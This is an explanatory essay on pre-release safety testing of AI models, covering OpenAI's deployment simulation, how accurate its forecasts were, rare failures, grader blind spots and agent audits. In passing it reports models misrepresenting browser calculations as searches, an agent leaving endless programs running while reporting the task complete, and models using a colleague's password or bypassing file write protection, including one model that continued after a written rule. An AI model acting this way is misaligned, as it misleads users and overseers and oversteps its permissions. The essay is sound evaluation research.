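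Petri 3.0 has an add-on that runs tests with the instructions and software a model will have in real use. The subject of a test can still reveal that it is a test, however. Anthropic notes that Claude models often mistake harmful situations for tests, so even a perfectly realistic emergency might look like a test.

### Deployment simulation

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, avoid most of these clues by starting from conversations that really happened. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

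1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and discard everything that came later.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix a grading procedure for each kind, and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecast.
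5. If the company releases the model, apply the same procedures to real conversations and compare the rates with the forecast.

Suppose someone asked the current model about a rash, followed its advice, and wrote back that the rash was spreading. The new model receives the conversation up to that point and answers the last message, so nobody at OpenAI has to think of a test about rashes.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The omitted conversations may include different uses, such as questions about a medical scan, so the study could miss harms that occur in them.

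For agents, regenerating a reply is harder because the reply may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions, using the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of similar actions. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a third model was given a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Without the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

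### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers first checked whether deployment simulation could predict if a known kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

The result is encouraging, but these percentages come from only 13 changes, so a single different outcome would move either figure by almost eight percentage points. Deployment simulation got 12 of the changes right and Challenging Prompts got seven. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts were about extremism, where every model had scored 0% and the method therefore predicted no change. On all 27 changes that both methods covered, including small ones, deployment simulation got 20 right and Challenging Prompts got 16.

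A developer could also assume that each kind of misbehaviour will be as common with the new model as with the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted in advance that deployment simulation would be more accurate than this assumption for GPT-5.4, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20, but on average it was no better.

They explain that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prediction of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that prediction in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine others. The explanation is fair, but it helps a developer less than it seems to, because nobody knows before release which rates will change.

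To guard against hindsight, the researchers registered their hypotheses before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and did not look at the real rates until they had fixed their forecasts. But they improved the method and revised the forecasts after the release, still without seeing the real rates, so the final forecasts were not true pre-release forecasts. They also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results, and both corrections made the comparison less favourable to their own method.

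Outside researchers can't repeat the study because OpenAI's conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The rates predicted from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. When two models were compared, the WildChat predictions were right 63.9% of the time about which would do better. An independent tester could use WildChat to find large differences between models, but not to verify a company's exact figures.

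### Calculator hacking

The study's largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool meant for searching the web to do a sum, then behaves as if it had searched for information. For example, if a user asks how much a trip will cost, the model might add up some numbers in the browser and present the total as something it looked up. The sum may be correct, but the user will think the prices came from a website.

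Deployment simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have given a much better forecast.

Most of the error apparently came from differences between the simulation and the real product. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the users' messages were real, the errors were still large. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with a different system from the product's, a difference they have since corrected. The explanation is plausible, but only forecasts for later models can show whether the correction worked.

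Calculator hacking is also the study's only example of a new behaviour that the method might have caught. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of a simulated release would have found it in advance. But they ran that search after they knew about the behaviour, and they call the result limited evidence. It shows that the simulated replies contained the behaviour and that a program could pick it out, but not that a team would have noticed it before release and understood its importance.

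### Rare failures

A random sample will probably miss a very rare failure. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10%. More than nine times out of ten, the sample will contain no example. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 30 million conversations. If the finished product had 100 million conversations a day, though, the failure would happen about ten times a day.

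Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this when estimating the overall failure rate. Suppose a failure happens only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of the total, and occurs in one of every 100,000 of them. A million conversations about medicines would contain about ten examples, and the developer would divide the measured rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. This works well if someone suspects medicines are the problem. If nobody does, the developer might sample more conversations about weapons instead and be less likely to find the failure than with ordinary sampling.

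The failure might also depend on something missing from the old conversations. If the new model is the first that can book appointments, people will make requests that no amount of old data includes.

### Recognising a harm in the sample

A harmful reply can be in the sample without anyone recognising it as harmful. With GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour and concluded that none occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, they would expect about 20 examples among the 700,000 conversations they checked, and the chance of getting fewer than ten would be about 0.5%. The calculation is sound, but it covers only the risk that a harm was missing from the sample, and it assumes that the search finds every new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times.

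The comparison after release can't test this assumption, because the same graders label both the simulated and the real replies. If the graders never treat a certain kind of reply as harmful, they will report a rate of zero both before and after release, and the forecast will look perfect.

Graders can also flag safe replies by mistake. If a grader does this for one reply in 10,000, it adds 10 cases per 100,000. GPT-5.4's measured rate of unsafe replies about self-harm was 3.7 per 100,000, so even a very low error rate could hide the real figure. OpenAI had previously checked its graders, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may be imperfect. They also warn that recognising deception often depends on reading a model's reasoning, which future models may write less clearly.

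A grader that reads one reply at a time will miss some harms. For example, a model that helps managers write job references might use the word "brilliant" in 12% of letters about men and 10% of letters about women. If every letter is friendly, the grader has no reason to flag any of them. With about 4,000 letters of each kind, a statistician would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A simulated release could easily provide that many, unlike most tests written by hand. But someone would have to think of comparing the letters by gender, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients by race.

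### Effects beyond a single reply

Deployment simulation discards everything after the user's last message, so it doesn't show how the user reacts to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. This is reassuring about the kinds of misbehaviour on their list, which graders can identify in one reply, but less so about harm that develops gradually, such as when a person asks the model for comfort every night and slowly stops calling friends. The list includes replies that encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. The forecast rate of such replies for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 32.1, although the study doesn't show that the missing turns caused this error.

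Agents can also do harm through actions that accumulate. In *Agents of Chaos*, a tester asked two agents to keep responding to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. They used about 60,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, which cost their owners very little. In a more worrying case, an agent asked to monitor a file started two programs with no stopping point and reported that the set-up was complete. A grader reading that report might conclude that the task was finished, but the programs would keep running until somebody noticed them.

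In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut a real coding session partway through and have an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges, leading the model being tested towards a chosen situation. In one situation, the model can't publish its work because its own password fails, but a named colleague's password is in a nearby file. Models used the colleague's password in 1% to 6% of audits, depending on the model. This affects a third party, because the work then appears under the colleague's name.

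In another situation, the model being tested had to change a write-protected file. All three models sometimes bypassed the protection. After the researchers added a written rule against doing so, two stopped completely, but Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, continued. Developers might want to know this before relying on written rules to fix a problem.

Starting from a real session also makes the audit harder to recognise as a test. The target's output suggested that it might be in a test in only five of 900 audits, and it expressed uncertainty each time. When a judge compared the continued sessions with other real ones, it picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios that Petri built from scratch. However, these comparisons used only ten original sessions, and three exchanges are still too few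 for most harms that accumulate. The researchers also had to choose each situation in advance, so the method is better at measuring problems they already suspect than at finding new ones.

Even a long test of a model may miss harm that comes from the system around it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testers should study how the parts of a system affect each other, as well as testing each part. In their example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a mental health chatbot provided by their company. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies the case as a crisis. The chatbot's language model receives a crisis plan and writes a suitable reply, but the employer now has a formal report about a moment of stress.

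The example is hypothetical, and Neumann and Singh propose directions for research without testing a method. Their suggestion would be hard to follow before release, because the developer of a language model may not know which databases and services its customers will connect to it. The company that builds the chatbot does know, so it could run the whole system on a few hundred ordinary complaints about work and count how many end in a report. The language model's developer would see only the last part of the process. If the developer tested the model with the crisis plan already in the prompt, it would probably record a kind and helpful reply.
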